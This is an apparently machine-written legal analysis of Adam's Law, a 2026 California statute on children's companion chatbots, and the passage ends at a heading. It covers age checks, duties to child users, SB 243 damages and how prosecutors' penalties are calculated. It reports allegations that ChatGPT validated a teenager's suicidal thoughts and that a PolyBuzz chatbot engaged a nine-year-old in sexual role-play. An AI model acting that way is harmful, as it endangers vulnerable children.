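# Civil liability and enforcement under Adam's Law, California's companion chatbot statute for children

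## What Adam's Law requires and of whom

Adam's Law is a California statute of 2026 on children's use of companion chatbots, conversational AI systems that can act as a friend or confidant. It began as Senate Bill 1119 and adds sections 21810 to 21818 to the state's Business and Professions Code. If a company breaks it, a public prosecutor may seek a penalty for every child affected, with a maximum of $5,000 if the violation was negligent and $15,000 if it was intentional. A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of certain duties, or a parent on the child's behalf, may also sue for actual damages. Most of the duties begin only on 1 July 2027, so any account of how courts will apply them is an interpretation of the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full.

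The Attorney General, district attorneys, and certain county counsel and city attorneys can sue for a civil penalty, which is money a court orders a defendant to pay the government for breaking a law. They do not need to prove a victim's loss. A child's own suit depends on a private right of action, which is a statutory right for an injured person to sue over a violation.

Adam's Law lets children recover actual damages, which compensate for harm that the plaintiff proves in court. It does not provide statutory damages, a sum set by the legislature that a plaintiff receives without proving the amount of the loss. California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, does provide them. Under LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an injured person recovers actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law does not mention punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added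 to compensation, although a June 2026 draft did. A court may also issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) or declare what the law requires of the defendant.

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which, his parents allege, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the bill's history to 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. He promised to work on a replacement. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on the subject but dropped it after other child safety groups objected. SB 1119 built on that measure's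 framework.

In July a coalition of trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. By 28 August OpenAI (2026) was urging Governor Newsom to sign it. The Senate passed the final version 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

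### Which chatbots and which companies

Adam's Law borrows its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. An AI system qualifies if it has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Showing human-like traits and being able to keep up a relationship over several conversations both count towards that last condition. Three kinds of product fall outside the definition:

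- bots that businesses or users employ only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as a smart speaker, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user.

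It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT counts, and a great deal of money could depend on the answer. The wording favours coverage because the test is what a system can do, regardless of its maker's purpose. Eichen and Leong (2026) read the definition this way in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, and expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly committee named ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots, reasoning that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats.

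Another law firm, Perkins Coie, read SB 243 more narrowly, stressing its limited focus on chatbots whose design engages users socially or emotionally. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, expected uncertainty to continue for general-purpose products. An operator might also cite the exclusion for productivity tools, but it covers only bots with no other use, and many people talk to ChatGPT about their lives. OpenAI seems to expect the law to cover ChatGPT, since its letter to the governor described the bill as promoting a safe, age-appropriate ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. That letter of political support would not bind the company in court, but it would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT is not covered.

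Adam's Law applies to operators, defined as persons who make a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The definition sets no minimum size or revenue. It excludes colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings, and employers or other entities that offer one only to their own personnel for work. It has no matching exclusion for primary and secondary schools, where most users are children.

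Most duties apply only to operators that allow children, defined as anyone under 18, to use their chatbots. A company that keeps children out must still determine users' ages and publish a high-level description of how it does so. Prosecutors can sue it for breaching either duty.

### Determining ages or protecting everyone

Section 21811 gives every operator a choice. It can determine each user's age, or it can treat all its users as children.

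An operator that takes the first option starts from the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 California law that also takes effect in 2027. Under that act, the provider of a phone's or computer's operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on the device. The operating system then converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When a user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request this bracket, which the act calls a signal. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. Under the act's latest text, in CalMatters's (2026) record of AB 1856, this knowledge extends to the developer's own website when the user logs in there from the same device. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal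 is wrong, it must use that information instead.

Someone who uses a chatbot only in a web browser may produce no signal. For such users the operator must instead meet a standard from California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Under that standard, which Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001* reproduces, the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The California Attorney General has until 1 January 2027 to adopt regulations on how to do this. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed rules would accept age estimates from facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether a user is a minor and reveal nothing else. The rules would not accept a user's bare statement of age.

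The app route relies on an age that somebody typed in while setting up a device, even though the browser route rejects self-declaration. The Digital Age Assurance Act protects a developer that complies in good faith from liability for an erroneous signal. A chatbot operator that treated a 14-year-old as an adult because the phone's signal indicated an adult would presumably invoke that protection against a claim under Adam's Law. The wording allows that argument but does not settle whether it would succeed.

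The second option avoids age checks, but the operator must give every user the protections that section 21812(d) and section 21813 reserve for children. It also cannot relax the default time and memory limits until it has actual knowledge that a user is not a child, so adults would face a two-hour daily cap until then. An app that sells romantic role-play could hardly operate this way, because one of the protections concerns simulated romance. The option looks more practical for a homework helper or similar service whose operator is willing to run one cautious version for everyone.

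### What operators owe child users

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks it poses to children and take reasonable steps to mitigate them. The assessment covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also publish a child safety policy.

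The core of the statute is section 21812(d), which has seven paragraphs. Their numbers matter, because children and parents can sue only over the first five, while prosecutors can enforce all seven. An operator that permits child users must provide:

1. A crisis protocol. It must reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child, and it must refer children to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. Children with linked accounts must know in advance that a parent may hear of such risks.
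2. General safeguards, including usage reminders, disclosures that a child can understand, and other design features that address the risks the operator has identified.
3. Protective default settings that only a parent can change. Memory of past conversations is off, and so are push notifications. A single continuous session lasts at most one hour, and a child's total time with all of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day. Parents must be able to adjust each setting and to block a child under 16 altogether, and the operator must actively promote these controls. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are.
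4. A notice that the child is dealing with an AI system, in language suited to a child, which the chatbot repeats during long conversations.
5. Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, which the next paragraphs describe.
6. An interface in which children and parents can find and understand the protections. The operator must test it with samples of both groups.
7. A public channel through which third parties can report child safety incidents to the operator.

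The fifth paragraph restricts what a chatbot may say more than any other paragraph does. Among other things, the chatbot must not encourage self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or violence. It must not engage in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child, or depict anyone in such material. It also must not discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or a suitable adult, or try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device.

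Other items concern attachment. They cover a chatbot that expresses or simulates romantic interest, claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, or claims a special understanding of the child. They also cover one that encourages the child to rely on it for emotional support, flatters the child disproportionately, discourages breaks, or asks for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The last two items are advertising in the chat that breaks the law's advertising rules, and helping a child get around parental controls or hide usage. A chatbot may still give a child suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

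The paragraphs differ in strictness. Whether a service limits sessions to one hour by default is a yes-or-no question, so a breach of the third paragraph should be fairly easy to show. The fifth requires only reasonable measures, so on a natural reading, one flattering or even dangerous reply would not by itself prove a violation, and the dispute would be about the operator's precautions.

Under the enacted text, an operator whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm may choose the crisis line instead of alerting parents. Press accounts have made this crisis duty sound firmer than it is; Lecher wrote that the operator will have to alert parents. A separate section, 21812.5, does require the operator to notify a parent, where practicable, once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed on the basis of conversations with the chatbot.

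The law makes a separate exception on memory for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may let them return to stored conversations, provided it does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. It may also turn on full memory by default for them if it has effective guardrails to stop memory from weakening its other safety measures. OpenAI had argued in its letter that memory helps ChatGPT recognise concerning patterns over time.

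### Advertising and data

Section 21813 bars an operator from selling personal information that it gathers from a child through the chatbot. The operator may use or share that information only to provide what the child asked for, to protect safety and security, to comply with the law and defend legal claims, or as Adam's Law otherwise authorises.

Operators may advertise to children within limits. An operator may not show a child advertisements based on the child's activity across other companies' sites and services or on personal information from the child's chats. It may show age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, rough location, device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses in the same session. It must label these advertisements clearly and may not use the same information to build a profile. It may be hard to distinguish an interest expressed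 in the session from personal information in a chat. The section also bans dark patterns (design choices that substantially impair a user's ability to decide freely) in the controls that section 21812 requires.

### When each part begins

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The act takes effect, including the age choice in section 21811 |
| 1 July 2027 | Sections 21812 (risk assessments and the duties to child users), 21812.5 (notice to parents and preservation of chat records) and 21813 (data and advertising) |
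| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to open a public complaint mechanism, and for operators' first interface tests |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first child safety audits of chatbots already on the market |

A child safety audit is an outside auditor's review of whether an operator complies with the law. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405, but these dates are the same in both.

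Adam's Law appears to leave children with fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. It deletes SB 243's specific duties towards users whom an operator knows to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and that deletion has no delayed start. From 1 January, operators must choose whether to determine users' ages or protect everyone, but the protections themselves do not start until July. Age signals will also be incomplete during those months, because GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), the original text of the Digital Age Assurance Act, allows until July for devices and apps already in use. SB 243's suicide and self-harm protocol, which covers users of every age, stays in force throughout.

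## The 2025 chatbot law and its $1,000 damages

SB 243, California's first statute on companion chatbots, gave injured people a right to sue operators. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, eighteen months before the comparable right under Adam's Law begins. Early state efforts to regulate chatbots mostly required businesses to disclose that a customer was dealing with a machine, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. SB 243 added duties on safety and reporting. It created no civil penalties, as Davis Polk lawyers noted in the Daily Journal, so its enforcement depends largely on private suits.

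Adam's Law does not change SB 243's section on damages, and the older law may be more valuable to a child with a small injury.

### What an injured person can recover

Under section 22605, a person who suffers "injury in fact" as a result of a violation may seek an injunction, damages, and attorney's fees and costs. The damages are the plaintiff's proven loss or $1,000 per proven violation, whichever is larger. Someone who proves a $300 loss and one violation recovers $1,000. Someone who proves a $5,500 loss recovers that amount unless she also proves at least six violations, in which case she recovers $1,000 for each.

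SB 243 does not define "injury in fact", a phrase from the law of standing (the rules on who may sue) that means a concrete harm to the plaintiff personally. California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair business practices, uses the same phrase but also requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. SB 243 does not, so on a natural reading physical injury or emotional distress would be enough. A user who discovered that an operator had no suicide protocol but was not harmed would probably have no claim. The injury must also result from the violation, so even a plaintiff who claims only the $1,000 minimum has to prove that the violation caused her harm.

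The section refers to "a person", not a user or a child, so a parent who paid for a child's treatment might try to sue over the parent's own loss. The damages formula was in the bill by July 2025, when an analysis by the California Legislature listed it alongside a requirement for independent audits. The enacted law kept the formula but dropped the audit requirement, which Adam's Law has now restored.

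It is harder to know what counts as one violation. Under the self-harm duty, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Suppose a man mentions suicide in 40 conversations and the chatbot never refers him to a crisis line. He could argue that the chatbot was not allowed to engage with him without a working protocol, so each conversation was a violation and he is owed at least $40,000. The operator could reply that it failed to maintain one adequate protocol, which is one violation with a minimum of $1,000. It might also argue that the statute only requires it to maintain a protocol, and that it did so even though the protocol sometimes failed.

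The wording of SB 243 supports both readings. Adam's Law is somewhat clearer about its civil penalties, which apply "per affected child" for each violation, but SB 243 specifies no such unit. If 10,000 people had the same experience as this man, the minimum would be $10 million under the operator's reading and $400 million under his. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that SB 243's private claim had drawn attention because the damages could be significant. Each person must show an injury, however, which should keep any such group much smaller than the chatbot's user base.

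Oregon's chatbot law, SB 1546, also sets damages at $1,000 per violation. A company that offers the same chatbot in California and Oregon could owe damages in both states, and their courts may count violations differently.

### What Adam's Law repeals and what it leaves

Adam's Law removes one subdivision of SB 243, section 22602(c), which contained the duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors.

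| Duty under SB 243 | Whom it protects | Status from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | In force |
| Maintain and publish a suicide and self-harm protocol | All users | In force |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | All users | In force |
| Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | All users | Begins 1 July 2027 |
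| Disclose that the chatbot is AI, whether or not anyone would be misled | Known minors | Repealed |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | Repealed |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct | Known minors | Repealed |

The $1,000 remedy covers any violation of SB 243's chapter of the code, so it still applies to the duties that remain there, for both adults and children. It does not cover the new duties, because Adam's Law puts them in a different chapter with a different remedy. For example, a child whose chatbot session runs past the one-hour default cannot claim $1,000 for it. Adults have no private claim under Adam's Law, so a 19-year-old harmed by a missing crisis referral would have to rely on SB 243 or general injury law.

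Some of the surviving duties are unlikely to produce damages. The annual report must describe the operator's suicide protocols and state how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. It may not include personal information about users, and the Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Operators must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but SB 243 gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, according to the lawyers' article in the Daily Journal. It is hard to see who could trace an injury to an operator's failure to file the report. The suitability warning is a slightly stronger basis for damages, because a parent might testify that she would have kept her child off the app had she seen it. The self-harm protocol is the most likely basis for a substantial claim, since a missed referral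 can come just before an injury.

### Six months without the duties to minors

The act's wording appears to create the gap between the repeal on 1 January 2027 and the start of the new duties on 1 July. In GovBuddy's copy of the act, the July date appears only in sections 21812, 21812.5 and 21813, and each time it postpones "this section". That wording does not postpone the repeal, which is in section 1 of the act.

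Section 21811, which takes effect in January, gives operators a choice between determining ages and protecting everyone. A child's lawyer might use it to get around the gap before section 21812 takes effect in July. The lawyer could argue that section 21811's cross-reference to "the protections afforded to children" under section 21812(d) brings those protections into force early for an operator that chooses to protect everyone. The argument seems weak, because section 21812 affords no protections to anyone until July. It would also help few plaintiffs, because an operator could determine ages instead, and the private claim in Adam's Law covers breaches of section 21812(d), not of section 21811.

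After the repeal, the general disclosure rule still gives some protection to a child who might mistake the chatbot for a person, but nothing replaces the break reminder until July. The most serious loss is the duty on sexual content. If a chatbot told a user the operator knew was 14 to engage in sexual conduct in March 2027, the operator would apparently breach no specific duty on that subject under either statute. Her parents could still sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the criminal law on child sexual abuse material would still apply.

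Operators may well keep their existing safeguards through those months because they need stricter ones by July. A company that switched off a child protection because the law briefly allowed it would also have trouble explaining that decision to a jury in a negligence case.

The gap seems to have attracted little public comment. Eichen and Leong mention both the repeal and the July start date, and describe the new obligations as replacing the old ones. The repeal may be partly a response to TechNet, a technology trade association. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded TechNet's concern about overlap with SB 243. That would explain why the Legislature removed the old duties, but not why it removed them six months early. The Legislature could fix the dates with an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law but needs a two-thirds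 vote in each house.

Another 2026 bill, SB 300, also by Senator Padilla, came close to changing the same subdivision. It passed the Senate 38 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026). The bill would have replaced the duty to take reasonable measures against sexual content with a flat duty to prevent it, and extended the rule beyond images. Its official digest described a standard of constructive knowledge, which covers what an operator should have known about a user's age, but the bill's text required actual knowledge.

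SB 300 did not become law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August 2026. The Senate gave Adam's Law its final vote the next day. SB 300 did not address the dates, but it might have closed the gap by accident if both bills had passed. When two California acts amend the same section in conflicting ways, the one chaptered last normally prevails, and SB 300's version of section 22602 kept subdivision (c).

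### The PolyBuzz suit

In the first week of December 2026, a California mother filed one of the first suits to invoke the chatbot law. She sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of a companion app called PolyBuzz, in Los Angeles County Superior Court. Her nine-year-old daughter allegedly found the app through a YouTube advertisement, although the girl's YouTube account was associated with a child under 13. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) reports the allegation that a chatbot posing as a classmate engaged the girl in sexual role-play, even though she had indicated early in the chats that she was under 13. Her mother says the girl has since needed ongoing therapy. Neither company had commented when the report appeared.

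The suit alleges negligence, product liability and a violation of California's chatbot law. The last claim presumably rests on SB 243, because Adam's Law was not yet in effect when the mother sued, although Barmann describes the law as enacted this year, which fits Adam's Law better. A claim under SB 243 can cover only conduct since 1 January 2026.

The girl's therapy and distress look like an injury in fact, but the breach may be harder to establish. The duty on sexual content applied only if the operator knew that the user was a minor, and Cloud Whale could argue that a remark in a chat log did not give it that knowledge. The duty covered visual material and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. A written scene in which a character describes sex with the user is not visual material, and the parties could dispute whether it is such a statement. The duty also required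 only reasonable measures. PolyBuzz has a restricted mode that blocks age-inappropriate conversations and that users cannot turn off once it is on. Cloud Whale may cite this mode as a reasonable measure, while the family can answer that it did nothing for a child who never turned it on.

The suitability warning could give the family a simpler argument. The girl was allegedly able to download and use the app without seeing any message about age restrictions. The Google Play Store listed it as mature, for users aged 17 and over, but SB 243 requires the operator to give its own warning on the app, browser or other format through which people use the chatbot.

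Google's position is different because it did not make PolyBuzz. Bradley (2026), in *Google, PolyBuzz sued over alleged abuse of nine-year-old girl*, reports that the girl downloaded the app through Google's store. SB 243's definition of an operator depends on who makes the chatbot available to users. A store that distributes the app arguably does that, though Google could respond that the definition describes the company that runs the service. A ruling would also matter under Adam's Law, whose definition depends on the same question.

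The repeal may also defeat any claim the family has under the deleted duties. In California, a right to sue that exists only by statute generally ends when the Legislature repeals the statute, even in pending suits, unless the right has vested or the repealing act contains a saving clause that preserves such claims. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Governing Board v. Mann* in 1977. Adam's Law has no saving clause for section 22602(c), so Cloud Whale could argue from January that the family's claims under those duties have lapsed. The family could answer that the Legislature did not mean to forgive past breaches, because it kept the damages section and replaced the duties with stricter ones. The repeal would not affect the claims for negligence and product liability, or a claim based on the suitability warning.

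### One missed crisis referral under both laws

If a 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot in September 2027 that she wants to hurt herself, and it carries on the conversation without mentioning a crisis service, she could plead breaches of both statutes in the same suit. Both require a protocol that includes referral to a crisis service.

Her age matters only under Adam's Law, where the operator might rely on her phone's signal that she was an adult. That signal would not help the operator against the SB 243 claim, because the SB 243 protocol protects every user. If the same conversation took place in March 2027, she would have only the SB 243 claim.

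The amounts depend on how badly she is hurt. The table assumes that she proves the breach and its connection to her harm. In the first case, she injures herself and proves $24,000 in medical costs and distress. In the other two cases, she has no physical injury, pays $300 for a counselling visit, and suffers distress that a court would not consider serious.

| Harm and breach | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
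|---|---|---|
| $24,000 in proven harm, one missed referral | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| $300 in costs and mild distress, one missed referral | $1,000 | Probably nothing |
| $300 in costs and mild distress, ten missed referrals | $10,000 if each one counts, otherwise $1,000 | Probably nothing |

In the first case she would not receive $48,000, because a court will compensate the same loss only once, even though both laws describe their remedies as cumulative. The results in the lower rows differ because Adam's Law requires either financial harm of more than $1,000 or emotional harm that amounts to serious emotional distress, while SB 243 has neither threshold.

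A $1,000 claim would not normally justify the cost of a lawsuit, but SB 243 makes suing more practical by also letting the plaintiff recover reasonable attorney's fees, which could easily exceed the damages.

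## Penalty suits by public prosecutors

Section 21816(a) lets public prosecutors sue over any violation of the chapter that Adam's Law created, including breaches of duties that children and parents cannot enforce. A prosecutor could sue an operator that never determined its users' ages, released a chatbot without a risk assessment, sold children's data, deleted chat records it had to keep, or skipped its audit.

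Most of the duties in Adam's Law start in July 2027, so a penalty suit over conduct in the first half of that year would have to be based on section 21811, which concerns age determination.

### Who may sue and what they may seek

Adam's Law uses the list of prosecutors in section 17204 of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The Attorney General and the state's 58 district attorneys can sue. City attorneys can also sue in cities with more than 750,000 people (Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco), as can the county counsel of counties that contain such a city. A full-time prosecutor in a smaller city can sue only with the district attorney's consent.

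A local office can probably seek penalties for violations affecting children across the state. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to pursue UCL penalties for violations outside his own county. Adam's Law uses the same list of prosecutors as the UCL and sets no geographical limit on their claims. A city attorney could therefore bring a statewide case even if the Attorney General chose to wait.

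Besides civil penalties, a prosecutor may seek reasonable attorney's fees, which the UCL does not provide, and any other relief that the court thinks proper. In GovBuddy's copy of the act, however, the clause on injunctive and declaratory relief begins "With respect to the Attorney General only". A district attorney who proves that a chatbot has no crisis protocol can ask for money, but apparently cannot use this section to obtain an order that the operator install one. If the clause on other relief covered injunctions, the restriction to the Attorney General would be pointless. The Legislature may have wanted to stop several local offices from obtaining conflicting orders about the design of one product. The restriction may matter little in practice, because every prosecutor on the list can seek an injunction under the UCL.

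The April 2026 version of the bill would also have let prosecutors seek punitive damages, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. A court would probably not award them as "other relief".

The penalties go to the office that brought the case. If the Attorney General wins, the money goes into the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund. This gives prosecutors a financial reason to sue. A small county office could pay for several years of work with one successful case. Defendants will probably object to that incentive.

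### How large a penalty could be

A negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child and an intentional one up to $15,000, so the total penalty rises quickly with the number of children.

| Children affected | One negligent violation | One intentional violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $150 million |
| 1 million | $5 billion | $15 billion |

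A second violation that affects the same children doubles each figure. With 10,000 affected children, the maximum penalty for two violations is $100 million if both are negligent and $300 million if both are intentional.

These are maximum amounts. Adam's Law sets no minimum and lists no factors for judges to consider when choosing a lower figure. A judge would probably consider the factors listed in the UCL, which include the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the misconduct and the defendant's net worth.

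*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case about pelvic mesh implants, is the best guide to how a court in the state might use this discretion. The trial judge found that the company and its subsidiary Ethicon had wilfully misled doctors and patients about the risks for nearly twenty years. He still set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum. If a judge set penalties under Adam's Law at half the maximum, the figures for 10,000 children and one violation would fall to $25 million and $75 million.

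The per-child formula works poorly for some duties. A company that keeps children off its chatbot might check ages properly but never publish the required description of its method. That breaks the law, but it is hard to identify a child whom the omission affected. The penalty may then be zero, which would leave an injunction from the Attorney General as the main remedy.

### Who is an affected child

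Adam's Law does not define "affected child", and the choice of definition could change a penalty by a factor of hundreds. Suppose an operator negligently releases a chatbot without the one-hour limit on sessions. Ten thousand children in California use it, 2,000 of them chat for more than an hour without stopping, and 30 suffer harm that a doctor can document. The maximum penalty is $50 million if every child user counts, $10 million if only those who chatted for more than an hour count, and $150,000 if only those with documentable harm count.

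An operator would have trouble persuading a court to count only the injured children. The Legislature knew how to require harm, since the subsection on private suits requires a child "who suffers an actual harm", but it chose the word "affected" for penalties. Counting the 2,000 seems closest to the ordinary meaning of that word, because a child who always logs off after ten minutes has the same experience with or without the limit. Every user might count for other breaches, such as selling the personal information of all 10,000 children, which would affect all of them whether or not any noticed.

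Operators can find little support in the legislative history for shrinking the per-child multiplier, which was in the April version of the bill. A June analysis by the California Legislature describes the penalties as applying to each violation and omits the words "per affected child", but this looks like shorthand. Presumably only children in California count, since the definition of an operator refers to users in the state.

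### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty also depends on how violations are counted. An operator that provided none of the four protective defaults in section 21812(d)(3) might have committed one violation of the paragraph or four. For negligent conduct affecting 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if the failure counts as one violation and $200 million if it counts as four.

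California courts have counted violations of older consumer laws in several ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which concerned door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state Supreme Court counted the people the sellers misled, not the separate false statements each person heard. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld a penalty of about $6.8 million that the trial judge had calculated by the day. The judge in the Johnson & Johnson case counted every deceptive communication. He found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and the penalties, at $1,250 per violation, came to nearly $344 million.

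The appeal court approved that method. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Brief in Opposition* (2023), the court relied on *People v. Morse* (1993), an earlier case about counting by communication, and stressed that the company had aimed its materials closely at patients with the relevant conditions and their doctors. A prosecutor could build on that point, because a chatbot writes each reply for one particular child, which is closer targeting than a brochure achieves. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm 40 times with each of 10,000 children, counting each of those replies would give 400,000 instances and a maximum penalty of $2 billion for negligence.

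The wording of Adam's Law makes that total hard to defend. The false advertising statutes prohibit each misleading statement, whereas section 21812(d)(5) requires an operator to take reasonable measures to prevent certain behaviour. An operator that takes no such measures has failed once, however many bad replies follow. The phrase "per affected child for each negligent violation" also implies that a single violation can affect many children, which would be odd if every reply to every child were a separate violation. A prosecutor would have a stronger case counting violations by duty, for example one for having no measures against romantic role-play and another for having none against encouraging self-harm.

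Johnson & Johnson also argued that the penalty denied it due process because it had no fair warning of the method for counting violations. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023. The first defendant under Adam's Law could make a somewhat stronger argument. Against Johnson & Johnson, the state could cite decades of decisions on how to count false advertisements, but no court has yet counted violations of a duty to design a chatbot safely.

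The state did not have to prove each communication individually. An accountant estimated the number from the company's data, and the courts accepted his total partly because gaps in the data meant it was probably too low. But the Court of Appeal struck out nearly $42 million in penalties for about 33,500 sales conversations and presentations, because there was no evidence of what the sales staff had said. A chatbot case would be less likely to fail for that reason, since the operator's servers may hold a transcript of every conversation.

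### Negligence and intent

The maximum penalty for an intentional violation is three times that for a negligent one, but Adam's Law defines neither term. Negligence normally means a failure to take reasonable care. For the duties that require only reasonable measures, a prosecutor who proves a breach will usually have proved negligence as well. An operator can breach a stricter duty without being negligent. This may be the case if, for example, the operator carefully tested its one-hour limit but an unforeseeable fault in a phone's software disabled it. The statute provides no civil penalty for such a violation, although the Attorney General could still seek an injunction.

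Intent is harder to define. A company might deliberately leave memory switched on for 14-year-olds because its lawyers misread the exception for users aged 16 and 17, without intending to break the law. The ceiling is $15,000 per child if the statute requires only a deliberate act, but $5,000 if it requires the company to know that it is breaking the law. Operators will argue for the stricter test because somebody chose almost every default setting, so a test based only on that choice would leave few negligent violations of that paragraph.

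Internal documents will often be decisive. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the state's brief describes a marketing director who refused to give patients more information because telling them that the mesh might need removal would be like digging her own grave. The equivalent in a chatbot case might be a manager's message rejecting a safeguard because it would reduce the time children spend on the app. A prosecutor could also use a risk assessment or audit that identified a problem months before the operator fixed it.

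### When a penalty is excessive

The US and California constitutions both prohibit excessive fines, which matters when a formula can produce penalties in the billions of dollars. In a 2005 case about free cigarettes, *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, the California Supreme Court told judges to weigh the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

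Johnson & Johnson also lost on this ground. Presiding Justice Judith McConnell noted that the $302 million left after the reduction was less than 1% of the company's $70.4 billion net worth (Insurance Journal, 2022). The largest chatbot operators would have the same difficulty challenging a penalty of that size. A start-up with 10,000 child users and $3 million in the bank would have a much better argument against paying $50 million.

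Whether a heavy penalty is justified depends on the nature of the breach as well as the size of the company. A court could more easily justify one for an operator that ignored children's suicidal messages than for one whose controls were merely hard to find. Adam's Law lets a prosecutor seek the same $5,000 per child for either, so matching the penalty to the conduct depends largely on the judge's discretion and the constitutional limit.

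### Adding penalties under the Unfair Competition Law

The UCL lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, so a breach of Adam's Law would ordinarily qualify. Section 21816(c) prevents private plaintiffs from using the UCL in this way but does not mention prosecutors. Gonzalez (2026), in *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*, describes the restriction on private plaintiffs as closing off one potential route for litigation.

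Prosecutors can probably claim penalties under both Adam's Law and the UCL. The Legislature barred only a "private cause of action", and section 21817 makes the remedies in Adam's Law cumulative to those in other laws. An operator could argue that the Legislature chose a specific penalty for these violations and did not intend prosecutors to add a general one. The Johnson & Johnson judgment weakens that argument, because it penalised the same kinds of communication under both the UCL and the False Advertising Law. If a court counted one UCL violation per child, the maximum UCL penalty for 10,000 children would be $25 million. The combined maximum for one violation of Adam's Law affecting those children would then be $75 million if it was negligent and $175 million if it was intentional.

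A UCL claim has other advantages for a prosecutor. It does not require negligence or intent, so it could reach the operator whose session limit failed through nobody's fault. The UCL also gives the prosecutor four years to sue. Adam's Law sets no deadline for penalty suits, so California's general one-year deadline for government suits on penalty statutes may apply. If it does, a prosecutor who learned in 2029 of a violation that ended in 2027 would be too late for the larger penalty but could still claim the $2,500.

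Prosecutors can use the same route to enforce SB 243, which has no civil penalties of its own. An operator without a suicide protocol is already breaking that law, and a prosecutor could treat the breach as an unlawful business practice without waiting for July 2027.

### New York's daily penalty

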